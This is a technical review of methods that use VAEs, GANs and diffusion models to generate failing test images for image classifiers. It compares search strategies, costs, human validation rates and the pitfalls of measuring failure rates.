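In a study presented at a software-testing conference in April 2025, Maryam and colleagues compared a variational autoencoder (VAE), a GAN and a diffusion model using the same genetic search, which alters latent vectors at random and keeps the most promising ones. The five tasks were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet classes "teddy bear" and "pizza". They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each task. For the GAN, they used BigGAN on the ImageNet classes and a much smaller conditional network on the other tasks.

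Each generator started each task with 100 seeds. The search skipped seeds that the classifier already misclassified and spent up to 250 rounds trying to turn each of the others into a failing test. Two of the study's 364 online assessors looked at each failing test. In the figures below, a test counts as valid only if both assessors judged it valid, and as usable if it also kept its label.

The table shows the losses at the larger of two step sizes. Each cell gives the numbers of correctly classified seeds, failing tests, valid tests and usable tests, in that order.

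| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 → 99 → 73 → 36 | 99 → 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 87 → 35 → 12 |
| SVHN | 66 → 66 → 26 → 8 | 84 → 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 → 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 87 → 54 → 37 |
| Teddy bear | 14 → 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 87 → 82 → 46 |
| Pizza | 25 → 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 73 → 63 |

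At this step size, the search nearly always made the classifier fail, so the number of failing tests is a poor measure of which generator is better. On CIFAR-10, the GAN produced 69 failing tests, but 47 were not clearly valid and another 17 no longer showed the right class, which left 5. For the diffusion model, 37 tests remained after 33 and 17 were excluded for the same two reasons. The paper's text gives this advantage as up to 32 times, but 37 is only about seven times 5.

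The GAN did better on both digit datasets. The researchers suggest that Stable Diffusion, which was trained on colour images, adapted poorly to greyscale MNIST digits, and that such images are too small and simple for the diffusion process to work well.

The VAE's main weakness on ImageNet was evidently that it lost too much detail when it reconstructed the test photographs. Before the search began, the classifier recognised only 14 of 100 reconstructed teddy bears and 25 of 100 reconstructed pizzas, although its overall ImageNet accuracy was 75 percent.

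The ImageNet comparison favours the diffusion model somewhat, because the researchers fine-tuned it separately for each of the two classes, while BigGAN covers all 1,000. The diffusion model's lead also varied by class, with 46 usable tests to BigGAN's 23 for teddy bears and 63 to 44 for pizzas. Two classes are too few to predict how many usable tests the models would produce for the other 998.

### Computing time and human time

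The benchmark also reports how long each generator takes to make an image and how many rounds the search needed on average. With 25 latent vectors in each round, the computing time for one usable test is

rounds × 25 × seconds per image × (seeds searched ÷ usable tests).

For CIFAR-10 this gives

- diffusion model: 14.18 × 25 × 1.903 × 87/37 ≈ 1,590 seconds, or about 26 minutes
- GAN: 25.78 × 25 × 0.00173 × 69/5 ≈ 15 seconds

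The calculation assumes that the program generates images one at a time and regenerates all 25 in every round. It leaves out training time and the classifier's running time. Generating images in batches would reduce both figures.

Someone must also inspect every failing test to find the usable ones. With the diffusion model, they inspect 87/37 ≈ 2.4 images per usable test, and with the GAN, 69/5 ≈ 13.8. The GAN figure is rough because it is based on five usable tests, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 42.

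| Task | Diffusion model: computing time | Diffusion model: images inspected | GAN: computing time | GAN: images inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78 min | 7.3 | 4 s | 2.3 |
| SVHN | 159 min | 23.8 | 10 s | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 26 min | 2.4 | 15 s | 13.8 |
| Teddy bear | 10 min | 1.9 | 50 s | 3.7 |
| Pizza | 12 min | 1.2 | 56 s | 2.3 |

On digits, the GAN needs less human inspection and less computing. On the other tasks, the choice depends on the prices of inspection and computing time. Weissl and colleagues paid raters about $2 for a survey of 23 questions, or roughly 9 cents per image. At that price, with one rater per image, the GAN's extra inspections on CIFAR-10 cost about a dollar for each usable test, so the diffusion model is cheaper if 26 minutes on a graphics processor costs less than a dollar. For pizzas, the diffusion model saves only one inspection, worth 9 cents, and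 needs 11 more minutes of computing.

Training time can reverse this comparison for a tester who cannot download a suitable model. Maryam and her co-workers list 15 days for training BigGAN on ImageNet and 30 minutes for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, whose developers had already done most of the training.

### Newer generators

Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, and generators have since become much faster. Researchers usually compare their quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. They pass real and generated images through a network called Inception, which describes each image by a list of features, and compare the mean and spread of those features in the two sets. For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score would be

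(μ_real − μ_generated)² + (σ_real − σ_generated)²,

so lower is better. Suppose the feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in photographs. A generator with mean 6 and standard deviation 2 scores 1, and so does one with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The first makes slightly wrong images and the second has lost half the variation, which matters more to a tester, but the score cannot tell them apart.

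Measured by FID, generators that need a single pass through the network have caught up with diffusion models that need hundreds. *CrossFlow* (2026) reports an FID of 1.62 on ImageNet in one step, compared with 2.27 and 2.06 for two well-known diffusion-type models that take 250 steps. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports 1.29, and in September *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) reported 1.11 with a few steps. If a generator took a tenth of a second per image and matched the diffusion model's yield on CIFAR-10, the 26 minutes would fall to about 83 seconds.

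A one-step generative model with a low FID might yield fewer valid test images than a model with a higher FID, because visible distortions would make some of its images invalid. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) reports such distortions in faces, underwater scenes and fine details from one-step models with low FIDs. One of these models scored 3.85, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 20.14 but made coherent pictures.

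Weissl and colleagues compared newer diffusion models with older generators for generating tests. For ImageNet, their tool HyNeA uses a recent transformer-based diffusion model. Raters judged that 79 percent of its failing tests kept their label, compared with 46 percent for the Stable Diffusion 1.5 method of Maryam and colleagues and 29 percent for Mimicry, which uses StyleGAN. They rated realism at 0.75, 0.44 and 0.39 respectively, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 20 raters gave valid responses, and the figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are based on just four images, because that method covered two of the ten classes.

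The comparison also suggests that diffusion models no longer have to be slower than other generators. Against one ImageNet classifier, producing a failing test took 94 seconds with HyNeA, 109 with Mimicry and 206 with the older diffusion method. Much of this gain comes from the search, since HyNeA follows gradients and ran the classifier about 25 times per test, compared with about 2,500 for Mimicry. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of a newer generator from the effect of a better search. *GIFTbench* (Riccio, 2026) describes software that lets testers compare generators under one search. It packages the benchmark's framework with a graphical interface and supports all three families of generator.

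### The classifier's own data or the web

BigGAN and the one-step models above learned from ImageNet, while Stable Diffusion and its successors learned from captioned images collected across the web. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking* reports an FID of 2.61 against the ImageNet validation photographs for RAE, a diffusion-type model trained on ImageNet. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 20.14 and FLUX.1-dev, another web-trained model, 25.67. The web-trained models' images resembled ImageNet less, but they scored higher on a program that predicts which pictures people prefer. The researchers acknowledge that the short prompt, "a photo of a" plus the class name, also put these models at a disadvantage.

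The same study collected 25,252 web photographs of ImageNet classes and checked them by hand. With these photographs as the reference set, RAE's FID rose from 2.61 to 10.79, while the FID of Scale-RAE, a text-conditioned model, rose only from 21.96 to 22.92. A smaller reference set tends to raise FID, but it should affect both models. RAE's advantage therefore comes partly from closely fitting ImageNet's style.

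A generator trained on the same data as the classifier is the better choice for testing how the classifier handles images like its training photographs. But gaps in that data affect both models. If no training photograph shows a wolf on sand, the classifier may well fail on such an image, and the generator is unlikely to produce one. A generator trained on images from the web can fill such gaps, but its images also differ in style from the classifier's usual photographs, which may cause some of the failures.

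The training data also affects how the tester specifies the label. A generator trained on ImageNet usually takes a class number, which is unambiguous but specifies only the class. A text prompt can also specify the background or weather, but its words can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called "crane", and the prompt "a photo of a crane" could produce either.

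Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) show in *SeFaR* how useful text control can be. Their tool uses a diffusion model to edit existing images, one described feature at a time, so its tests are still perturbations. In a driving task, they changed the vehicle ahead, then only its colour, and found that blue, green and teal vehicles consistently led to failures. They also found that adding a dust storm could stop a network from detecting big rocks on Mars, although none of the available rover images showed one.

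### The guidance scale

Diffusion models have a setting, the guidance scale, that controls how strongly the requested class or prompt influences the image. At each denoising step, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt (ε_prompt) and once without it (ε_none). The program then uses

ε = ε_none + s × (ε_prompt − ε_none),

where s is the guidance scale. At s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at s = 1 the program uses the estimate made with the prompt. Above 1 it exaggerates the difference. If the two estimates for one value are 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 1.4 gives 0.34, a scale of 3.5 gives 0.55 and a scale of 7 gives 0.9. Computing two estimates also roughly doubles the cost of each step.

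A higher guidance scale makes the image more likely to show the requested class, but it reduces variety and can introduce artefacts. For SiT, an ImageNet-trained model in the same benchmark, raising the scale from 1.5 to 7 worsened the FID from 3.83 to 22.44 but raised the Inception Score from 254 to 467. The Inception Score is higher when the Inception network classifies the images confidently and they cover many classes. Images that are easy for one classifier are probably easy for others too, so a tester who raises the scale to protect the labels may also remove the unusual images that would have caused failures. Failure rates measured at different scales are therefore not comparable.

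Maryam and her co-workers used a guidance scale of 3.5 for the seeds and 1.4 when they altered the latent vectors. They say this promotes variety among the seeds and keeps the altered images faithful to their labels. But they also say that higher values tie an image more closely to its prompt, so their choice should have the opposite effect. At the lower scale, the diffusion model may have produced some images that didn't match their labels. Changing the scale may also have altered the images by itself, in which case the search did not cause every difference between a seed and its failing test.

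GANs have a similar control called truncation, which moves each latent code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ between 0 and 1.

At ψ = 1 truncation changes nothing, and smaller values give more typical images. Merabishvili and colleagues tried several values with StyleGAN2 and had people check 25 candidate tests for each. On MNIST, the number accepted rose from 11 without truncation to 20 at ψ = 0.6, then fell to 17 at ψ = 0.5. The average perceptual distance between accepted images, a measure of variety, fell from 0.194 to 0.152 and then to 0.143. On CIFAR-10, truncation to 0.6 raised the number accepted from 13 to 17 and lowered the distance from 0.424 to 0.383. Moderate truncation produced more valid tests but somewhat less variety.

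### Mode dropping

A generator may also leave out whole kinds of image at any setting. Researchers call this mode dropping, and the mode collapse of GANs is its severe form. Suppose that 10 percent of dog photographs show the dog from behind, and that a classifier gets half of those wrong but only 2 percent of the others. Its true failure rate is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 6.8 percent.

If the generator never produces a dog from behind, the tester will measure an error rate of 2 percent, which leaves out any errors on rear views. Drawing a million images instead of a thousand makes this figure more precise but does not correct it. A search cannot find those errors either if no latent vector produces a rear view. A lack of failing tests in some region is therefore evidence that the classifier is safe there only if the tester knows that the generator covers that region.

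Coverage can be used to check whether a generative model reproduces the variety of real images. It is the share of real images that have at least one generated image close by in a feature space. A related measure, density, counts how many generated images fall close to real ones. If all the generated images cluster around one of four real photographs, density can be high while coverage is only 25 percent.

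In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) applied these measures to thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025, using 200 ImageNet classes. They also trained classifiers on the generated images alone and tested them on real photographs. When the prompt was just the class name, newer models tended to produce worse training images, and many of the models that led to poor classifiers had high density and low coverage. Newer models also tended to give worse results for object detectors. Detectors trained on real images scored 20.2, compared with 11.9 for those trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.1 for those trained on images from Qwen-Image, released in 2025. They used a low guidance scale of 2, so heavy guidance does not explain the decline.

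In one study, classifiers trained on real photographs had relatively little trouble with images generated from class names. A tester who uses such prompts with a recent model may get a reassuringly low failure rate because the model mostly produces typical, well-composed pictures.

*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite. People judged which of two sets of eight images varied more in a named attribute, such as the colour of apples. Of the five models compared, the newer Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 did best. But a model can vary the colour of its apples and still show them all in the same polished style. The study compared models with one another, whereas Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared them with real photographs, which is closer to what a tester needs to know.

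More detailed prompts help. When Adamkiewicz and his co-workers used captions written from real photographs, coverage rose considerably, though a tester needs such photographs to write the captions. Fine texture barely improved, partly because these models work on compressed images. Compressing real photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder and decoding them again was enough to make them worse training data. Accuracy fell from 73.0 to 70.5 percent for classifiers trained on the full images, and from 51.6 to 37.6 percent for those trained only on fine detail. Generated tests may therefore miss faults that depend on fine texture, even when the prompts cover every scene.

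Other researchers have changed the generator itself. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) describes a way to get more varied images from existing models such as FLUX with little loss in how well they match the prompt. In *ROMS-IMLE*, Vashist and Li (2026) use a training objective that discourages omissions. For every real image, training finds the nearest of many generated images and adjusts the generator to bring it closer, so every real image without a close match adds to the loss. Their generator reached an FID of 2.56 on ImageNet, generating each image in one step.

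Such training makes the model less likely to omit kinds of images, but it may still omit the kind a tester cares about. The tester can check by counting how many of the generated dogs face away from the camera before concluding anything from a lack of failures on those dogs.

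## Searching the generator for images the classifier gets wrong

A tester who has chosen a generator can draw latent vectors at random, generate the images and keep those that the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier errs on a share q of such images, each failing test takes 1/q draws on average, or 10,000 draws for a classifier that errs once in 10,000 images. Generating 10,000 images takes three and a half minutes with BigGAN and more than five hours with Stable Diffusion 1.5, at the speeds that Maryam and colleagues measured for ImageNet pictures. Random drawing is good enough when the classifier is weak or the generator is fast. For accurate classifiers and slow generators, most tools search the latent space instead.

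### Random draws against guided search

*Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, Technical University of Munich, 2025) measures how much a search helps. The researchers trained conditional variational autoencoders on MNIST and on photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. For each test, their program draws a latent vector whose entries all lie between −1 and 1, then takes 20 steps. At each step, it calculates whether raising or lowering each entry would increase the classifier's error, and moves the entry by 0.05 in that direction. No entry can end up more than 0.5 from its starting value.

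The table gives the share of images each classifier got wrong with and without these steps. The search runs the classifier 21 times per test, compared with once for a random draw, so the last column divides the gain by 21.

| Classifier | Random draws | Guided search | Gain per test | Gain per classifier run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary network | 0.21% | 14.73% | 70 times | 3.3 times |
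| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.86% | 75 times | 3.6 times |
| Traffic signs, ordinary network | 7.78% | 75.87% | 10 times | 0.5 times |
| Traffic signs, more accurate network | 1.74% | 44.17% | 25 times | 1.2 times |

The 75-fold gain is measured per finished test. Per run of the classifier, the search finds at most three to four times as many failures as random drawing, and even this overstates its advantage, because each of the 20 steps also needs a gradient calculation. The search is useful mainly for classifiers that rarely fail. For the weaker sign classifier, the tester could have found the same number of failures with less computation by drawing more images at random.

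The failure rate for random draws also depends on the range the tester draws from. The weaker sign classifier got 2 percent of the images wrong with entries between −0.5 and 0.5, and 33 percent wrong with entries between −2 and 2. The bell curve used in the autoencoder's training has the same spread as a uniform range of about ±1.7. The range of ±1 therefore favours typical images, and drawing from the bell curve itself would probably raise the random failure rate and reduce the gain. But vectors far from the centre can also decode into unrealistic pictures, and the study still treats the requested class as the right answer for those.

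Speth and his co-workers also tried to trace failing tests to a fault. They trained sign classifiers on data in which images with bright borders had wrong labels, searched for failing tests and grouped those whose latent vectors lay close together. With 10 percent of the training labels altered, the average vector of one group of 385 tests decoded to a sign image with bright borders. That vector was 0.41 from a reference point for the planted fault, while every group found for the unaltered classifier was more than 1.09 away. The search seems to have contributed less than the grouping. When 30 percent of the labels were wrong, about 1,000 of 2,000 random draws for one sign already had bright borders, and the search raised that to about 1,200.

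### Genetic search

The benchmark by Maryam and her co-workers uses a version of genetic search. Unlike the Munich method, which needs gradients from inside the classifier, a genetic search needs only the classifier's confidence in each class.

1. The program generates the seed's image and drops the seed if the classifier gets it wrong.
2. It makes 25 copies of the latent vector and adds a different random amount to every entry of each copy.
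3. It turns the copies into images and scores each one.
4. If the lowest score is below zero, it returns that image as a failing test.
5. Otherwise it keeps the ten vectors with the lowest scores, combines pairs of them into 15 new ones, adds random amounts to the new ones and goes back to step 3, for up to 250 rounds.

The score, or fitness, of an image x is

fitness(x) = confidence in the expected class − highest confidence in any other class.

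Suppose the seed should show a teddy bear, and the classifier gives "teddy bear" a confidence of 0.55 and the highest-scoring other class 0.30. The fitness is 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25. Some rounds later, an image gets 0.41 for "teddy bear" and 0.46 for the other class, so its fitness is −0.05 and the search stops. The fitness can guide the search because it falls before the classifier's answer changes. An image with a fitness of 0.18 is still classified correctly, but it is a better parent for the next round than one with a fitness of 0.25.

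To combine two vectors, the program cuts both at the same random place and joins the start of one to the end of the other. For example, combining (0.2, −1.1, 0.7, 0.4) and (−0.5, 0.9, 1.3, −0.2) with a cut in the middle gives (0.2, −1.1, 1.3, −0.2). If the best score has not changed since the previous round, the program doubles the size of the random amounts, then restores the original size once the score changes.

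Keeping each entry of the latent vector within the range seen in the generator's training is a weak safeguard. If that range is −4 to 4, a BigGAN vector with 128 entries can still reach a length of 4 × √128 ≈ 45, four times the typical length of 11.3, and BigGAN's training included no such vectors.

The benchmark used two initial step sizes, one ten times the other. With the smaller step, only 8 of the GAN's 99 MNIST seeds led to a failing test within 250 rounds, compared with 96 for the larger. For the diffusion model's pizzas, both steps nearly always produced a failing test, and people accepted similar numbers of the tests (65 and 63), but the smaller step took 84 rounds on average and the larger took 13. On house numbers, the larger step cut the diffusion model's usable tests from 15 to 4. A tester therefore has to try different step sizes for each task and have people check the results.

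*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) had already used a genetic search on latent vectors, but with a different score. It encodes a labelled test image and adds random amounts to the resulting latent vector. An image that the classifier still assigns to the original class gets an infinitely bad score. Once the class changes, the score is the distance between the new latent vector and the original one, and smaller is better. SINVAD starts with images already on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary and brings them back towards the original image, whereas the benchmark's search approaches the boundary from the correct side and stops after crossing it.

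This produces images very close to the boundary. Kang and his co-workers checked this by switching off random parts of the classifier and measuring how much its confidences varied. For MNIST, the variation was 0.75 on SINVAD's images and 0.14 on ordinary test images. Many of SINVAD's images are also ambiguous to people. One could be a 4 or a 9, so either answer from the classifier is hardly a mistake.

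### Mixing in a rival class

Random changes to a latent vector mostly don't move the image toward any particular class. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) introduced Mimicry, which picks a target class first. It generates an image of the requested class and takes the classifier's second most likely answer as the target. If the image shows a car and the second answer is "truck", Mimicry generates a truck and mixes its features into the car.

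Mimicry uses StyleGAN, a GAN that first converts the random latent vector into an intermediate vector w with a separate part for each layer of the generator. In StyleGAN2, the first three parts mainly control shape and viewpoint, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest control colour. For each layer i, the program computes

wᵢ′ = κᵢ wᵢ(car) + (1 − κᵢ) wᵢ(truck),

where κᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1. At κᵢ = 1 the layer keeps the car's features. With κ = 0.6 in the first three layers and 1 in all the others, the car's shape moves part of the way towards the truck's while its colours stay the same. The search looks for a good list of weights, a much smaller task than choosing every latent entry.

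Its main objective is to make the two confidences equal. Write a for the confidence in the original class and b for the confidence in its rival. The program minimises

|a − b| / (a + b).

For the teddy bear above, this gives 0.25/0.85 ≈ 0.29 at the start and 0.05/0.87 ≈ 0.06 at the end. A second objective rewards lists of weights that differ from earlier ones, so that the search does not converge too soon. A near-tie can fall on either side of the boundary, so an image can meet the main objective and still get the right label. Mimicry was designed to explore boundaries, and only some of its results are failing tests.

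Choosing a rival class keeps the search near the boundary between that class and the original. On ten ImageNet classes, with up to 15,000 classifier predictions for each image, the original class had dropped out of the classifier's top two answers in 7 percent of Mimicry's images and 59 percent of SINVAD's. An image classified as something other than a car or a truck is of little use for studying the boundary between those two classes, and may simply be damaged. Part of the difference between the tools may come from their generators, since SINVAD's variational autoencoder is weaker on ImageNet than Mimicry's generator.

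### Truncation as a limit and as a search

Mixing can still produce pictures that people do not recognise. Truncation, set by ψ, pulls a latent code towards the average, which reduces this risk but also makes the pictures somewhat less varied. Merabishvili and colleagues built truncation into two searches.

The first truncates the codes of the source class and a rival class, then mixes them in a proportion λ, from 0 for the pure source to 1 for the strongest mix. A binary search finds the smallest λ that changes the classifier's answer. If the answer changes at 0.5, the program tries 0.25. If it does not change there, the program tries 0.375, and so on. Ten steps locate the change to within a thousandth, if the answer changes only once between 0 and 1. The program also rejects images that differ too much from the source.

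The second search starts with an untruncated image that the classifier gets right and, without using a rival, lowers ψ step by step until the classifier's answer changes. Each step brings the image closer to the generator's average for that class, so the image it gets wrong is usually more typical than the starting image. In one case, people could not recognise the untruncated digit but could recognise the version at ψ = 0.55, which the classifier got wrong.

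The table shows how many seeds each method used to find 25 candidate tests and how many of these candidates people accepted. The adaptive version lowers ψ until the classifier accepts a seed that would otherwise be unusable.

| Search | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing without truncation | 504 seeds, 11 accepted | 431 seeds, 23 accepted | 275 seeds, 13 accepted |
| Mixing at ψ = 0.6 | 455 seeds, 20 accepted | 392 seeds, 24 accepted | 158 seeds, 17 accepted |
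| Mixing with adaptive ψ | 161 seeds, 15 accepted | 169 seeds, 22 accepted | 255 seeds, 13 accepted |
| Lowering ψ only | 499 seeds, 19 accepted | 93 seeds, 25 accepted | 266 seeds, 16 accepted |

The paper concludes that mixing finds more faults than truncation alone. This is true on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the settings are well chosen, but on Fashion-MNIST, lowering ψ took 3.7 seeds per accepted test, fewer than any form of mixing. The adaptive version saved many seeds on the two greyscale datasets but almost none on CIFAR-10. With 25 candidates per method, differences of two or three accepted images could be due to chance.

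### One step, or every combination

All these searches run the classifier repeatedly and use its answers to choose the next image. LATTE, the 2026 method from *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, takes one step and stops. It encodes a labelled test image as a vector z, encodes an example of another class as a vector a, and by default moves three tenths of the way:

z′ = z + 0.3 (a − z).

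An entry that is 1.0 in the seed and −1.0 in the example becomes 0.4. LATTE's autoencoder has a fixed codebook of 512 short vectors. Before decoding, the program replaces each part of z′ with the nearest of these vectors, which helps keep the result close to patterns from training. The next test uses a different example and so a different direction.

No test depends on an earlier result, so the program can generate and classify images in large batches. LATTE took 51 to 54 seconds to run 10,000 ImageNet tests, compared with about 200 for Mimicry. It also changed the classifier's answer more often than Mimicry, by 9 to 29 percent across six classifiers. Nobody checked whether the images still showed the original class, so some of the extra "failures" may be correct answers to altered pictures. Larger steps increased this risk. Beyond a step size of 0.3 or 0.4, the number of changed answers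 levelled off while the images kept moving away from their seeds.

Encoding and decoding an image can also change the classifier's prediction by blurring the image, as the benchmark's variational autoencoder did with most of its teddy bears. LATTE's autoencoder reconstructs images better, but the published comparison of step sizes starts at 0.1. A run with a step size of zero would show how many changes come from reconstruction alone.

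CIT4DNN, from 2024, takes its plan from combinatorial testing, an older method for ordinary software. Suppose three latent numbers can each be low (L) or high (H). There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values for every two numbers:

- L, L, L
- L, H, H
- H, L, H
- H, H, L

Software testers call such a list a covering array. It relies on the assumption, stated in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures depend on only a few factors at once. The fourth test will reveal a failure that occurs whenever the first number is high and the third is low, but no test in the list will reveal one that occurs only at H, H, H.

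According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), CIT4DNN divides the latent space of a variational autoencoder into regions that are equally likely under its normal distribution. If a single latent entry were divided into three regions, the boundaries would be at about −0.43 and 0.43. CIT4DNN then draws test images from the combinations of regions in a covering array.

*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that CIT4DNN looks for rare inputs without targeting the classifier's weaknesses. The LATTE experiments support this objection on the number of failures found. Each tool generated 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, and two classifiers disagreed on 2,696 of CIT4DNN's and 4,726 of LATTE's. But unlike a guided search, a covering array gives the tester a record of the combinations tried. The tester learns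 nothing about parts of the latent space that a guided search never visits. After a CIT4DNN run without failures, the tester can at least name the pairs of regions in which the sampled images caused no error.

### Training a small network for each test

The genetic searches and Mimicry may need thousands of images per test, which takes a lot of computation with a diffusion model. Weissl and colleagues designed HyNeA to need far fewer. It first generates an image x₀ of the requested class from noise and checks that the classifier recognises it. It then copies some blocks of the diffusion model and connects the copy to the original through layers whose weights are all zero, so at first the copy has no effect and the model still produces x₀.

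The program then trains only the copy and the layers that connect it, leaving the original model unchanged. Write x(θ) for the image that results when the trainable weights are θ, and f_t(x) for the classifier's confidence in the wrong class t. The program minimises

L(θ) = ‖x(θ) − x₀‖₂ − log f_t(x(θ)).

The first term is the size of the pixel change, and the second falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the wrong class. If that confidence rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the second term falls from 1.61 to 0.51. The program works out how to change the weights by tracing their effect on the finished image back through every denoising step. It adjusts the weights and generates the image again, repeating until the classifier makes a mistake. Each test trains a new copy of the weights.

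HyNeA therefore doesn't need example failures to learn from, but it needs gradients from both the diffusion model and the classifier. A tester who can only send images to a classifier over the internet cannot use it.

Weissl and colleagues compared HyNeA with Mimicry and GIFTbench on ten ImageNet classes. GIFTbench applies the benchmark's genetic search to Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the average number of classifier runs and the average time per test.

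| Classifier | HyNeA | Mimicry | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 25 runs, 94 s | 2,498 runs, 109 s | 700 runs, 206 s |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 25 runs, 98 s | 2,485 runs, 110 s | 282 runs, 190 s |
| ViT-L-16 | 17 runs, 64 s | 2,529 runs, 121 s | 318 runs, 213 s |

HyNeA needs few classifier runs, but each round takes nearly four seconds because it has to run the whole diffusion process and then trace it backwards. Mimicry takes about 0.04 seconds per image. The number of classifier runs would matter more if the classifier were slow. HyNeA's times had a standard deviation about as large as their mean.

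The clearer advantage is that 79 percent of the images kept their label, compared with 29 percent for Mimicry and 46 percent for GIFTbench. The 79 and 29 percent figures come from only 20 images each. The raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.34, on a scale where 0 means they agreed no more often than chance and 1 means they always agreed. If chance alone gave 60 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.34 would mean that two raters agreed about 74 percent of the time.

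If each image counts as one yes-or-no result, the 95 percent confidence intervals are roughly 57 to 91 percent for HyNeA and 14 to 51 percent for Mimicry. HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. GIFTbench's four images are too few for any conclusion. The comparison also put Mimicry at a disadvantage. To treat the tools alike, the researchers replaced Mimicry's objectives with HyNeA's, including the penalty on pixel changes, and limited it to 2,700 classifier runs per test, down from 15,000 in its original experiments.

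### A failing image is not a failure rate

HyNeA and GIFTbench made all three ImageNet classifiers fail in every finished test. These results prove that there are images the classifiers get wrong, but they don't measure how often the classifiers would get an ordinary image wrong. A search that always succeeds has a 100 percent success rate whether the classifier gets one image in 20 wrong or one in a million.

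A search can find failures that random sampling rarely hits. Suppose a generator has a single latent number z, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the classifier fails only when z is between 2.00 and 2.01. Random draws land in that interval about once in 1,900 attempts, but a search that starts at 1.5 and moves z in the direction that lowers the classifier's confidence can get there in a few steps. With more latent numbers, random draws can be far less likely to land in the failing region, while the search may reach it just as easily.

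The tester can also raise or lower the failure percentage by changing the search settings. When Speth and his co-workers let each latent entry move by 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, the weaker sign classifier failed on 49, 76 or 91 percent of the finished tests, respectively. This was the same classifier each time, and its failure rate on random draws was about 8 percent. The same problem affects the searches by Dunn, Song and their co-workers, and any comparison in which one tool "finds more failures" than another, because the results depend on the tool as much as on the classifier.

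A search with limited effort can still show where a classifier is weak. Kang and his co-workers gave SINVAD 1,000 attempts for each pair of digits and counted how often it found an image that the classifier moved from the first digit to the second. They then trained classifiers on data in which they had deliberately swapped some 0 and 1 labels. As they swapped more labels, SINVAD's success rate for that pair rose early, while the error rate on held-out images rose only after they had swapped many. The Munich search succeeded on 99.9 percent of tests for the "bicycles crossing" sign but on only 2.6 percent for "no entry", which has a distinctive shape and colour. These figures rank digits or signs by how easily the search can cause an error. The ranking helps in deciding where to collect more training data, but only if the search sometimes fails, because a search that always succeeds gives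 every digit or sign the same score.

### When the search turns into a pixel attack

HyNeA's objective closely resembles that of an ordinary adversarial attack. A pixel attack searches for a small change p that makes f_t(x₀ + p) large. HyNeA searches for weights θ that make f_t(x(θ)) large and keep x(θ) close to x₀ in the same ℓ₂ norm. The only difference is that HyNeA has to make the change through the diffusion model. If the trainable copy is flexible enough to make the model add a faint pattern, the solution that best meets the objective may be the pattern that a pixel attack would have found. HyNeA would then amount to a perturbation test of a generated image, despite the extra work of using a diffusion model.

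The form of the objective creates this danger, but the published results give some reason to think that it did not dominate. HyNeA's images averaged 0.74 to 0.78 in structural similarity to their starting images, where 1 means identical. Edits within the usual pixel bounds would normally score close to 1. Mimicry's images scored about 0.2, so they had changed far more, and they also lost their labels more often. HyNeA may have kept labels more often partly because it changed the images less.

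An average can hide individual cases, so a tester should check each failing test separately. The simplest check is to compute the ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ sizes of the difference between the failing image and its starting image. If both are within the usual bounds, a pixel search could have found the same weakness with much less computation. The tester can also shrink the image slightly and enlarge it again. If the error disappears, it probably depended on a fine pattern and not on what the picture shows. Mimicry and the genetic searches are less able to build such patterns, because they cannot follow the classifier's gradient and they change only the generator's usual inputs.

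### Seeds that fail at once

Many of these tools discard images that the classifier gets wrong before searching. Mimicry, HyNeA and the search that lowers ψ start only from images the classifier recognises, as does the benchmark's program. LATTE starts only from test images that the classifier gets right. Mimicry's developers explain that a misclassified image already causes a failure, so there is nothing left to search for.

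That reasoning makes sense for a tool meant to show which change turns a right answer into a wrong one. But a tester who wants to know how the classifier behaves loses the most informative images, the ones it gets wrong before any search. These failures are the most likely to resemble what the classifier will meet in use, because nothing has pushed them towards a mistake. They also take far fewer images to find. In the benchmark, the classifier misclassified 27 of the diffusion model's first 100 pizzas, one failure for every 3.7 images. The search then turned the other 73 into failing tests, using about 313 images for each.

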